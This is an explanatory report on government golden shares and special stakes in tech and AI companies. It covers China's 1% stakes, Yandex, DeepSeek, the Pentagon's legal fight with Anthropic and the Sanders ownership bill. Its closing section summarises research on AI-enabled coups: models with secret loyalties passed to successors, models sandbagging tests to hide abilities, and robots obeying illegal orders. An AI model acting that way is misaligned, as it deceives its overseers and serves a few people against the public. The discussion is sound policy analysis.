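Chinese state bodies own about 1% of the companies that run Douyin, Weibo and several other large internet platforms. Officials call these holdings "special management shares". A typical stake gives the state a board seat and a say over what the platform publishes. These stakes mainly concern news, video and comment, whereas the U.S. Steel share protects plants and investment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is behind most of the stakes, also regulates the country's internet.

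The idea began as a way to loosen state control. In 2013 Xi Jinping proposed that state funds take small stakes in large media companies, which could then grow with private and foreign money while the state kept some influence, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a report by the corporate data company Sayari. Regulators later applied the idea to internet companies that the state had never owned. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a January 2023 Financial Times report republished by the NZ Herald. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued a rule telling internet news services to adopt the system.

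The state buys shares in a Chinese operating company, not in the parent that foreign investors own. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so many groups control their Chinese operating companies through contracts instead of shares. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that Weibo Corporation, registered in the Cayman Islands, owns no equity in Weimeng, one of the Chinese companies through which it operates. Four employees own 99% of Weimeng, and a state-backed company called WangTouTongDa owns the other 1%.

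### ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary

The best-documented stake is in Beijing ByteDance Technology, which held some of the licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao when Yang and Goh (2021) reported the purchase. The corporate register recorded the deal on 30 April 2021. Daily Sabah reported that the buyer, WangTouZhongWen, had three state owners: a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a subsidiary of China National Radio, and a Beijing cultural investment company.

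WangTouZhongWen paid 2 million yuan, or about $310,000, for its 1% of ByteDance's subsidiary. The subsidiary was raising its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan at the time, as Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese government builds stake in TikTok-owner ByteDance* (2021) reports, so the state paid face value. That price would value the whole company at about $31 million, far too low for the business behind Douyin. But the discount may be smaller than it looks, because ByteDance's parent also controls the subsidiary through contracts, which may leave the shares with little claim on the profits.

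The subsidiary's articles gave the state much more than a 1% shareholder would normally get. According to the documents the Financial Times saw:

- WangTouZhongWen nominates one of the three directors.
- That director has a say over strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and votes on the top three executives and their pay.
- The company needs that director's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in effect its chief censor.
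- The director can chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair.
- The board meets at least every quarter, and whenever that director proposes a meeting.

WangTouZhongWen chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. Wu had once written on Weibo that he wanted to "cut off the dog head" of Chinese liberals with Western values.

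The other two directors can outvote Wu on some business questions, but he can veto the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief. The Financial Times describes this as a right to appoint the chief censor, but the clause it quotes only requires the director's approval, so the company could still choose the candidates. The power over dismissals may matter more. ByteDance already had an editor-in-chief, Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of its Party committee. Once the clause took effect, the company could no longer dismiss an editor its managers disliked if the regulator wanted the editor to stay.

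ByteDance says the stake has no effect outside China. TikTok's *Myth vs. Fact*, a sheet for American readers, says Chinese law requires media licences for certain news and information products and describes the 1% stake as a common arrangement for companies offering them. It adds that no government official sits on the five-member board of ByteDance's parent. A ByteDance spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the subsidiary had never been the group's parent company.

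This is probably right about the shareholder's legal rights. The articles of a subsidiary can't give Wu a vote at the parent, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) also noted that ByteDance had sold the stake in its domestic company rather than the holding company that includes TikTok. But those rights are an incomplete measure of the Chinese government's influence, because officials can put pressure on ByteDance's staff and offices in China without using the share.

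Sayari cites media reports that the state bought the stake to keep control of TikTok's algorithm when Donald Trump tried to force a sale of the app's American business. The licensing explanation fits the dates better, because the CAC's rule was already four years old and the state had bought its stake in Weimeng the year before. In May 2022 ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service. Sayari suspects that ByteDance wanted to hide the connection with the state, while The Information reports that it wanted to stop people confusing its Chinese business with its offshore parent, and the new name is consistent with both explanations.

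### Weibo, Alibaba, Tencent and Kuaishou

When the ByteDance purchase became public, investors and lawyers told Oster and Osawa, two reporters at The Information, that Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou would probably be next, and they were right about all three.

| Group | Chinese subsidiary | State holder | Year | What is known about the holder's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | WangTouTongDa, owned by the CAC's fund | 2020 | One of three directors |
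| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | WangTouZhongWen, partly owned by the CAC's fund | 2021 | One of three directors; veto over the editor-in-chief; content committee |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022 | A new director; the company denies that the holder has a veto |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | A company owned by the CAC's fund | 2023 | A new director who shares a name with a CAC official |
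| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | A company linked to the CAC's fund | 2023 | None published |

Two people involved in the Alibaba purchase told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at Youku, a video service, and UCWeb, a browser. The stake was in the subsidiary responsible for those services, which is separate from Alibaba's shopping business.

The companies cared who held the stakes. Tencent was pushing for a state body from Shenzhen, its home city, and executives at the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. They may have expected a local government to care more about a large employer and taxpayer than the national censor would. Tencent seems not to have got its way, because the entity that bought into its subsidiary in October 2023 has the same supervisor and legal representative as the CAC's other investment companies. The stake in Kuaishou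 did go to a local broadcaster, but Kuaishou denied that the broadcaster had a veto, so 1% stakes may not all carry the same rights as the one in ByteDance.

Nobody can count these stakes reliably. Sayari notes that Chinese corporate records don't label them, so researchers must look for clues such as a 1% holding, a state-owned shareholder further up the ownership chain and a new director with no background in the company. A shared name is weak evidence if the name is common.

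### What a stake adds to censorship

China's government could censor these platforms without owning shares in them. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* describes a system that makes platforms primarily responsible for policing their own content and controls news more strictly than other material. Weibo was policing its content effectively long before the state bought a stake. *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012) found that the company's own censors shortened the life of sensitive topics and kept them from spreading beyond a core of interested users. A regulator's power to take away a licence is also far more drastic than one vote out of three.

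That power may be too drastic for everyday use, though. Platforms have a commercial reason to censor as little as they can get away with, because lively posts attract users. From outside, a regulator can see what a platform has published but not its instructions to moderators or its plans for next year, both of which a director on the board can ask for.

A board seat also lets officials intervene earlier. Suppose a video app plans to stop delaying live broadcasts, which would leave its censors no time to cut anything. A regulator might learn of the change only when it launches, and then have to order the company to reverse it. A director can object while the change is still a proposal. As at Granite City, the most effective use of the power would leave no written refusal, and the public would never hear about the plan or the objection.

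The state already had some influence over appointments through the Communist Party's branches inside companies. Ma and Hu, in *中國民營互聯網企業的「非正式」監管*, studied these branches at China's 100 leading internet companies in 2020 and described them as a form of informal regulation. The branches can influence decisions and recommend Party members for important jobs. But most companies took part energetically only when it was useful or necessary, and those earning most of their money abroad showed little interest. A right written into a company's articles doesn't depend on the company's enthusiasm, and this may be the clearest thing that ByteDance's editor-in-chief clause adds.

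Companies also had something to gain from the arrangement. Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) summarises an essay by Angela Xiao Wu, who argues that private platforms gave up some decision-making power to obtain streams of news data, a key business asset. The state remains the majority owner of China's news media. This is close to conditional consent, except that the state used its control over news to get the share, much as the US government got its share in U.S. Steel through its power to block a takeover. Wu also finds that the stakes ended up limiting the companies' ability to profit from global markets, so the platforms gave up more for the news than the terms of the bargain suggested.

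The CAC writes rules for platforms, supervises their content and controls the fund that appoints their directors, roles that other countries at least partly separate. A company that objects to a director's decision would have to complain to the CAC itself. China's leaders face no competitive elections, so Shleifer and Vishny's model of jobs for votes explains little here. The leaders still gain politically from controlling what the public reads, and most of the burden falls on the platforms, which pay the moderators and lose users.

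The effect of the stakes mostly has to be inferred. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said that the investments in ByteDance and Weibo's parent, Sina, had enabled the government to appoint directors, veto important corporate decisions and have a more direct say over content. ByteDance's articles of association support the claim that such rights exist, but they can't show how often Wu used them. No public record describes a state-appointed director having a post removed or refusing an editor's appointment.

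No published study appears to have measured how the stakes affected content. The closest research, summarised in PoliSciData's *China’s State Propaganda Goes Decentralized*, covers more than five million videos and 18,000 accounts linked to the state on Douyin. It shows that officials post on the platform in enormous numbers, which they could do even if the state owned no stake in it. Because the state bought into different companies in different years, researchers could compare how quickly each platform deleted sensitive posts before and after the purchase. But the state may have bought the stakes when it did because it was already tightening control, in which case deletions would have sped up anyway.

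### Yandex in Russia

Russia used a golden share at Yandex, its largest search company, but ended up controlling the news there by other means. In 2009 Yandex sold the share for €1 to Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. The share let Sberbank stop anyone from acquiring more than 25% of the company, which addressed the fear of a foreign takeover. It gave Sberbank no say over search results or headlines.

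Ten years later, a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%. Yandex's shares were listed in New York and mostly in foreign hands, so the bill threatened its ownership structure. In November 2019 Yandex offered a compromise that gave the special share to a new Public Interest Foundation, and the sponsor withdrew the bill. The foundation's board came from universities, business and educational organisations and Yandex's own management. It could block holdings of 10% or more, nominate two of the parent company's 12 directors, and stop transfers of important technology or Russian users' data. In some circumstances it could temporarily replace the head of the Russian business. The foundation was formally more independent than a CAC fund, although Yandex had created it under the threat of a law.

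None of these powers covered the ranking of news. From January 2017, Russian law made large news aggregators liable for the stories they carried unless those stories came from registered media outlets. Yandex's news service therefore relied on registered outlets, whose coverage the government could influence. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lev Gershenzon, a former head of the service, publicly accused Yandex of helping to hide the war from Russians. Yandex sold the service that September to VK, a social media group controlled by state-linked companies.

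Yandex's Dutch parent sold the rest of its Russian business to a group of Russian investors in July 2024. Russia required foreign sellers to accept a discount of at least half, which cost the parent's shareholders far more than the golden share had. Judging by Yandex, a government with strong media laws may not need a shareholder's rights over content. The Chinese arrangement looks more unusual by comparison, because at ByteDance the state wrote its influence over the censor into the company's articles of association.

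### Chinese AI developers

As of early December 2026, no public report documents a special management share in a Chinese company whose main business is developing AI models. The nearest case is the state's investment in DeepSeek, which closed its first outside funding round in June 2026. Investors had to invest through a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, give up voting rights and agree not to sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The only exception was the state-run National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time.

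The state fund invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek at a valuation of more than 330 billion, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. That is about 0.3% of the company, less than the usual 1%, but a stake's power depends more on its terms than its size. Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) cautions that the terms have not been officially confirmed. Huxiu reports that Liang controls all the votes, but also that the state fund has some, apparently on matters of computing power. A vote limited to one subject would make the stake a little more like a golden share. The fund may also have a board seat, because Huxiu says outside investors get neither votes nor seats and names the fund as the exception. None of these accounts mentions a veto or any right over what DeepSeek's models produce, so the stake is best treated as an ordinary investment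 on unusually good terms.

The state's role at DeepSeek may be larger than this one stake. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company was seeking more funds to expand its computing capacity. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes a round of nearly $16 billion, more than twice the reported size of the June round, that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Investors who provide that much money may gain influence without any special rights, especially if DeepSeek needs more from them later.

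The Chinese state already has 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three companies that develop large AI models. It bought those stakes to oversee news, video and social media, and its published rights at ByteDance refer to an editor-in-chief and a content safety committee. It is not publicly known whether that committee also has a say over the answers of ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao.

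## The US government's leverage over AI developers in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to get Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, to change its terms of use. The Pentagon held no golden share in the company and was only a large customer. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of military work, and Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Senator Bernie Sanders, meanwhile, proposed a more direct form of control, public ownership of half of each large AI company.

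### Two limits on the use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the company's reasons in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

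The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put similar language into every AI contract.

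Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, and to stop other agencies and contractors from working with it. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

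Any customer may insist on terms and buy elsewhere if it doesn't get them, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But the ultimatum also threatened Anthropic's business with others, so it worked like conditional consent.

### Four measures in a week

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted his order to federal agencies and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth published his own post a little over an hour later, and on 3 March he formally designated the company under two laws.

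| Measure | What it prohibited | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Any federal agency using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out | California court: unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post | Any military contractor doing any business with Anthropic | California court: unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under a 2010 law | Anthropic supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | California court: unlawful |
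| Designation under a 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors using Claude in the Pentagon's information systems | Appeals court: lawful |

The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic most, because many companies that sell to the military also buy AI for unrelated work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion. The company's own executives estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate.

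The California court suspended the first three measures on 26 March. The fourth stayed in force because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go to the appeals court in Washington, which on 8 April refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had given its staff 180 days from 6 March to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline passed about three weeks before the appeals court decided whether the exclusion was lawful.

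### Why the California court found retaliation

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her main evidence was the government's explanation, a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids.

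The memo also raised a concern that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, can't see what users type, and can replace a model only with a new one that the Pentagon tests first. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do that, and that the government had no specific reason to expect it of Anthropic.

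She also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards in the 2010 law. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure was available and explain this to Congress, but his six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, so the official who wanted the concession also assessed the danger of Anthropic's refusal.

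Michael's behaviour counted against the memo. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. It's hard to see why officials would accept a tool from a company they expected to commit sabotage, even if they wanted a powerful tool badly enough to accept some risk.

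Anthropic did not win on every point. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected as insufficiently supported its claim that Trump lacked any legal authority to order all agencies to stop using its products. The ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, agreed with Judge Lin that invoking national security can't end judicial review. But Thayer argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a vital tool.

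### Why the appeals court sided with the Pentagon

That uncertainty persuaded two of the three appeals judges. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 25 September 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

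Differences between the two laws explain part of the conflict with California. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and also covers someone who may "manipulate" a product's design to deny its use. A company that openly builds refusals into its model fits the 2018 law more easily, because that law doesn't require the person to be an enemy or act in secret.

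Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The objection has some force, because almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such refusals are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude nearly any developer. The majority would presumably answer that the Pentagon must still show a risk to national security, and that it had particular incidents to cite.

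Those incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned a use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

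The prohibitions on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were also only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Refusals that come from training are different because they can stop a task that the contract allows. But Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone for permission when it needed an exception to the contract. If so, the contract might also have forced officers to wait for Anthropic's answer during an emergency.

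### One timeline, two conclusions

The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the new term. The majority therefore concluded that the refusal, not the speech, caused the exclusion.

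Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The two restrictions had applied since the working relationship began, and private talks about them had stayed polite. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after newspapers reported the dispute, and they acted the day after Amodei's public statement.

Amodei refused the term and publicly criticised it on the same day, so timing alone can't show which of the two the government was responding to. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, since he demanded that the company agree, not that it stay silent. But Michael's memo lists the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown, which supports Lin. The government could say that a supplier who makes a private negotiation public is harder to trust, but the speech would then still be part of its reason.

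They also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair hearing. Lin cited *Ralls*, the wind farm case, in finding that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it beforehand. The 2018 law normally requires notice first but allows a delay when national security is urgently at stake. The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. The Pentagon reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Hegseth had called the decision "final" in February, so Anthropic had reason to doubt how open that review would be.

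The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was also retaliation.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In August Axios reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*,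 2026).

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those contractors run for it. Lin's ruling bars the government from enforcing Trump's order to the other agencies or punishing contractors who use Claude for unrelated work. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

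Anthropic had more legal protection than Nippon Steel did when Joe Biden blocked its purchase of U.S. Steel. Both supply chain laws require written findings, and judges could examine whether the evidence supported them, a review that Section 721 rules out. But Hegseth could still announce a penalty on social media, have his staff write the justification the following week, and keep part of the penalty in force for at least nine months.

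### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. According to Roll Call (2026), the threshold is $200 million in annual sales, and the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

The companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, so the size of the public stake depends on whether the 50 percent is measured before or after those shares are issued. American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, quotes the bill as taxing "50 percent of all outstanding equity interest". If a company with 100 shares issues 50 new ones to the government, the government owns 50 out of 150, or a third. To give the government half, the company has to issue 100. Sanders clearly intends the government to own half, since his article on the plan is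 called *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. An investor who held 10 of the original 100 shares would then see a 10% stake shrink to 5%.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the public's votes. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them, Columbia Gorge News reports. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the commission would use its shares to block decisions that "hurt the American people" and push for ones that help them. Sanders also wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board.

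The commission's independence would depend heavily on when a president could remove its members. If a president could dismiss them at will, one person could control the votes at every large American AI company. A new president might have to wait years to appoint a majority if members served long, overlapping terms and could be removed only for proven misconduct. Senate confirmation offers some protection, though less when the president's party controls the Senate.

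The standard for blocking decisions, "hurting the American people", is also very broad. It gives companies no more guidance than "the national interest" gave investors in Elf. A commissioner could apply it to a dangerous model, a round of layoffs or a chatbot that mocks the president. Ordinary shareholders don't have to justify their votes either, but they don't usually own half of several competing companies.

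### Profits, votes and vetoes

Trump also spoke in June about the government taking stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly offered a 5% stake. The power a stake gives a government depends on its type. Besides voting shares and golden shares, a government can hold passive equity, which brings a share of the profits but no say in how the company is run.

The table applies these differences to an imaginary AI developer where selling the company requires more than half of all shareholder votes and the board approves new models by majority vote.

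| Government's holding | Share of profits | Can it stop a sale? | Can it stop a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, no votes | 5% | No | No |
| 5%, with votes | 5% | Only with many allies | No |
| One third, with votes | 33% | Only with allies | No |
| Half, with votes and half the board | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Golden share covering sales | None | Yes | No |

Board seats would give the government more influence than shareholder votes over most decisions about AI. Shareholders vote on directors and mergers, but rarely on which model to release or which customers to serve. With half the seats on each board, the government could block anything that came before the directors, a far wider power than its golden share in U.S. Steel gives it. A 5% stake on ordinary terms would give it almost no such power, although a company that had just made the government a shareholder might hope for friendlier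 treatment in return.

Unlike a golden share, the Sanders plan would also make the public share the cost of a refusal. If the commission blocked a profitable product, the public fund would bear half the loss and might pay smaller dividends to every American.

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly reported to hold a golden share in a company that mainly develops frontier AI models. China's 1% stakes in internet companies come closest. Nippon Steel needed the president's approval to buy U.S. Steel, but an American AI developer that isn't for sale needs no such approval, so a president who wanted a golden share would have to offer something else in exchange. The Pentagon offered Anthropic access to government work in exchange for accepting a contract term, and Anthropic refused even though it expected to lose billions of dollars.

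## Would a state veto over AI developers check or concentrate power?

No government is known to hold a golden share in a frontier AI developer, so arguments about one rest on predictions of how executives and politicians would behave. Supporters of state control fear that a few executives could use advanced AI to stop courts, legislatures, voters and rivals from constraining them. Opponents fear that a president with a veto could do the same with more legal authority, and much of the same research supports both fears.

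### How AI could help a few people seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen once AI systems surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. It describes three risk factors: systems that openly obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

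Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, but AI systems that replaced them might never refuse. In one scenario, a head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't settle which comes first, so they carry out some illegal orders.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would do its normal work while serving someone its users don't know about. A chief executive could tell the company's internal AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into its successors. If an army later bought weapons run by those models, the executive could take control of the weapons.

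Developers also use new models internally for months before releasing them. An executive or official could demand sole use of the strongest ones, citing security or productivity, and then get strategic advice and hacking tools that no opponent could match.

Forethought considers company leaders, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. The evidence is mainly scenarios and the history of ordinary coups. When Forethought wrote this in April 2025, models could already deceive users about their aims, but only in basic, easily discovered ways.

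A small group might also gain control without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a future in which Americans still vote, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. In this scenario, voters get generous handouts and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy.

### The case for a veto

The argument that a government veto would guard against these dangers has four premises:

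1. Company leaders could use advanced AI to gain power that nobody else could check.
2. Outsiders could find out in time.
3. A veto could stop them.
4. The holder would use the veto for the public.

The danger from company leaders is plausible, partly because the checks inside AI companies depend on a few people. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November. A trust with no financial interest in the company can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

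At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though a safety committee can halt the release. But a formal power over an executive may not last long in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

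Finding out in time is much harder. Forethought warns that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking and may not see its training data. A model with a secret loyalty could also deliberately do badly in tests to hide its abilities. Davidson was somewhat more hopeful in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He pointed out that an executive who planted a secret loyalty would have to worry about employees, training records and tests not yet invented. Someone might examine a stored copy of the model five years later and expose the plan.

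A golden share doesn't solve this problem by itself. Its holder could usefully refuse consent until auditors had seen the training data, but would need to know what to ask for. A government with good auditors and a legal right of access could learn just as much without a veto.

A veto could stop a dangerous plan only if the company needed permission to carry it out. A golden share could cover public releases, military contracts and mergers, which happen at a definite time and involve other people. It would be much harder to write a veto that covers what a chief executive privately asks an internal model to do.

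Forethought recommends that contracts between governments and AI companies let either side veto particularly dangerous projects or uses. It also suggests that regulation could require approval before some dangerous developments. Unlike the proposed contracts, a golden share gives a new veto only to the government.

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for half-public ownership rests on the belief that the holder would act for the public. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the books, songs, computer code and conversations of the whole society, yet a handful of billionaires now decide what happens to them. He wants public votes and board seats to change that. According to his office, he also wants Americans to be able to slow AI down.

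The origin of the training data is a better argument for sharing profits than for a veto. A novelist whose books helped train a model may deserve payment, but that doesn't make a government appointee a good judge of whether the model is dangerous. Wu also treats sharing AI's economic gains and strengthening public oversight as separate aims. Sanders's point about democracy is more persuasive, because voters can replace a president after four years but can't replace a founder who controls half the shareholder votes.

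His bill would also make it harder for a president to fill the commission with loyalists, because the president could choose nominees only from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. The U.S. Steel share has no such safeguard, since Trump holds it himself.

### The case against

Forethought's research justifies watching AI companies, but it also gives a reason not to trust a government that holds a golden share, because it lists heads of state among the likely coup leaders. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups but are less secure against elected leaders who remove the limits on their own power. He considers Venezuela the clearest example.

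In Davidson's comparison of the two routes to power, a company's leaders have exclusive access to their best models from the start, but they have to hide any loyalty they build into them. A president can openly demand loyal AI and claim a legitimate reason, but can get exclusive access only by intervening heavily in a company's development work. A golden share with a veto over new models would give the president an official reason to intervene. It could therefore remove the president's main obstacle, while company leaders would still face theirs, the need for secrecy.

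A government holding a golden share could also demand obedience in return for its consent. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, warn that a president who owned part of an AI company could pressure it to serve political goals and call this protecting the public's investment. They doubt that a company's agreement to give the government shares could be voluntary, because the government also affects its contracts, energy supply and data centres. A president with a golden share could make the same demands and justify them as safety measures.

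In 2015 Renault's board wanted to keep one vote per share, but a French law gave long-term shareholders, including the state, double votes unless shareholders opted out. The economy minister spent about $1.3 billion on extra shares, temporarily raising the state's stake from 15% to almost 20%, and blocked the board's proposal. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites this as an example of a golden share, though it was a blocking stake. That makes the example more worrying, because a minister with a true golden share over the voting rules could have blocked the proposal without spending anything.

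Giving consent in exchange for concessions isn't always harmful. California's attorney general set conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring, and a memorandum between them gave the company's safety committee explicit authority to halt releases. The attorney general used a power to object to create a check inside the company, and the committee holds that authority rather than the state. The check depends on how well the committee does its job, but a governor can't use it to demand favours.

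Independent companies can limit a government, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight might make a coup by a company less likely but abuse by a government more likely. Audits for secret loyalties also involve this trade-off. A well-meaning company might want a hidden way to disable its models if a president used them to seize power, but a thorough auditor would find it and have it removed.

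The protection independent companies give depends on what the president needs. Suppose three developers each have a 60% chance of agreeing to build a surveillance tool. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is about 94% (1 − 0.4³), so a president who needs just one willing supplier will probably find one. But the companies that refuse still have powerful models, which journalists, courts and opposition parties can use. That is much closer to the protection Forethought has in mind when it argues for several competing developers over one national project.

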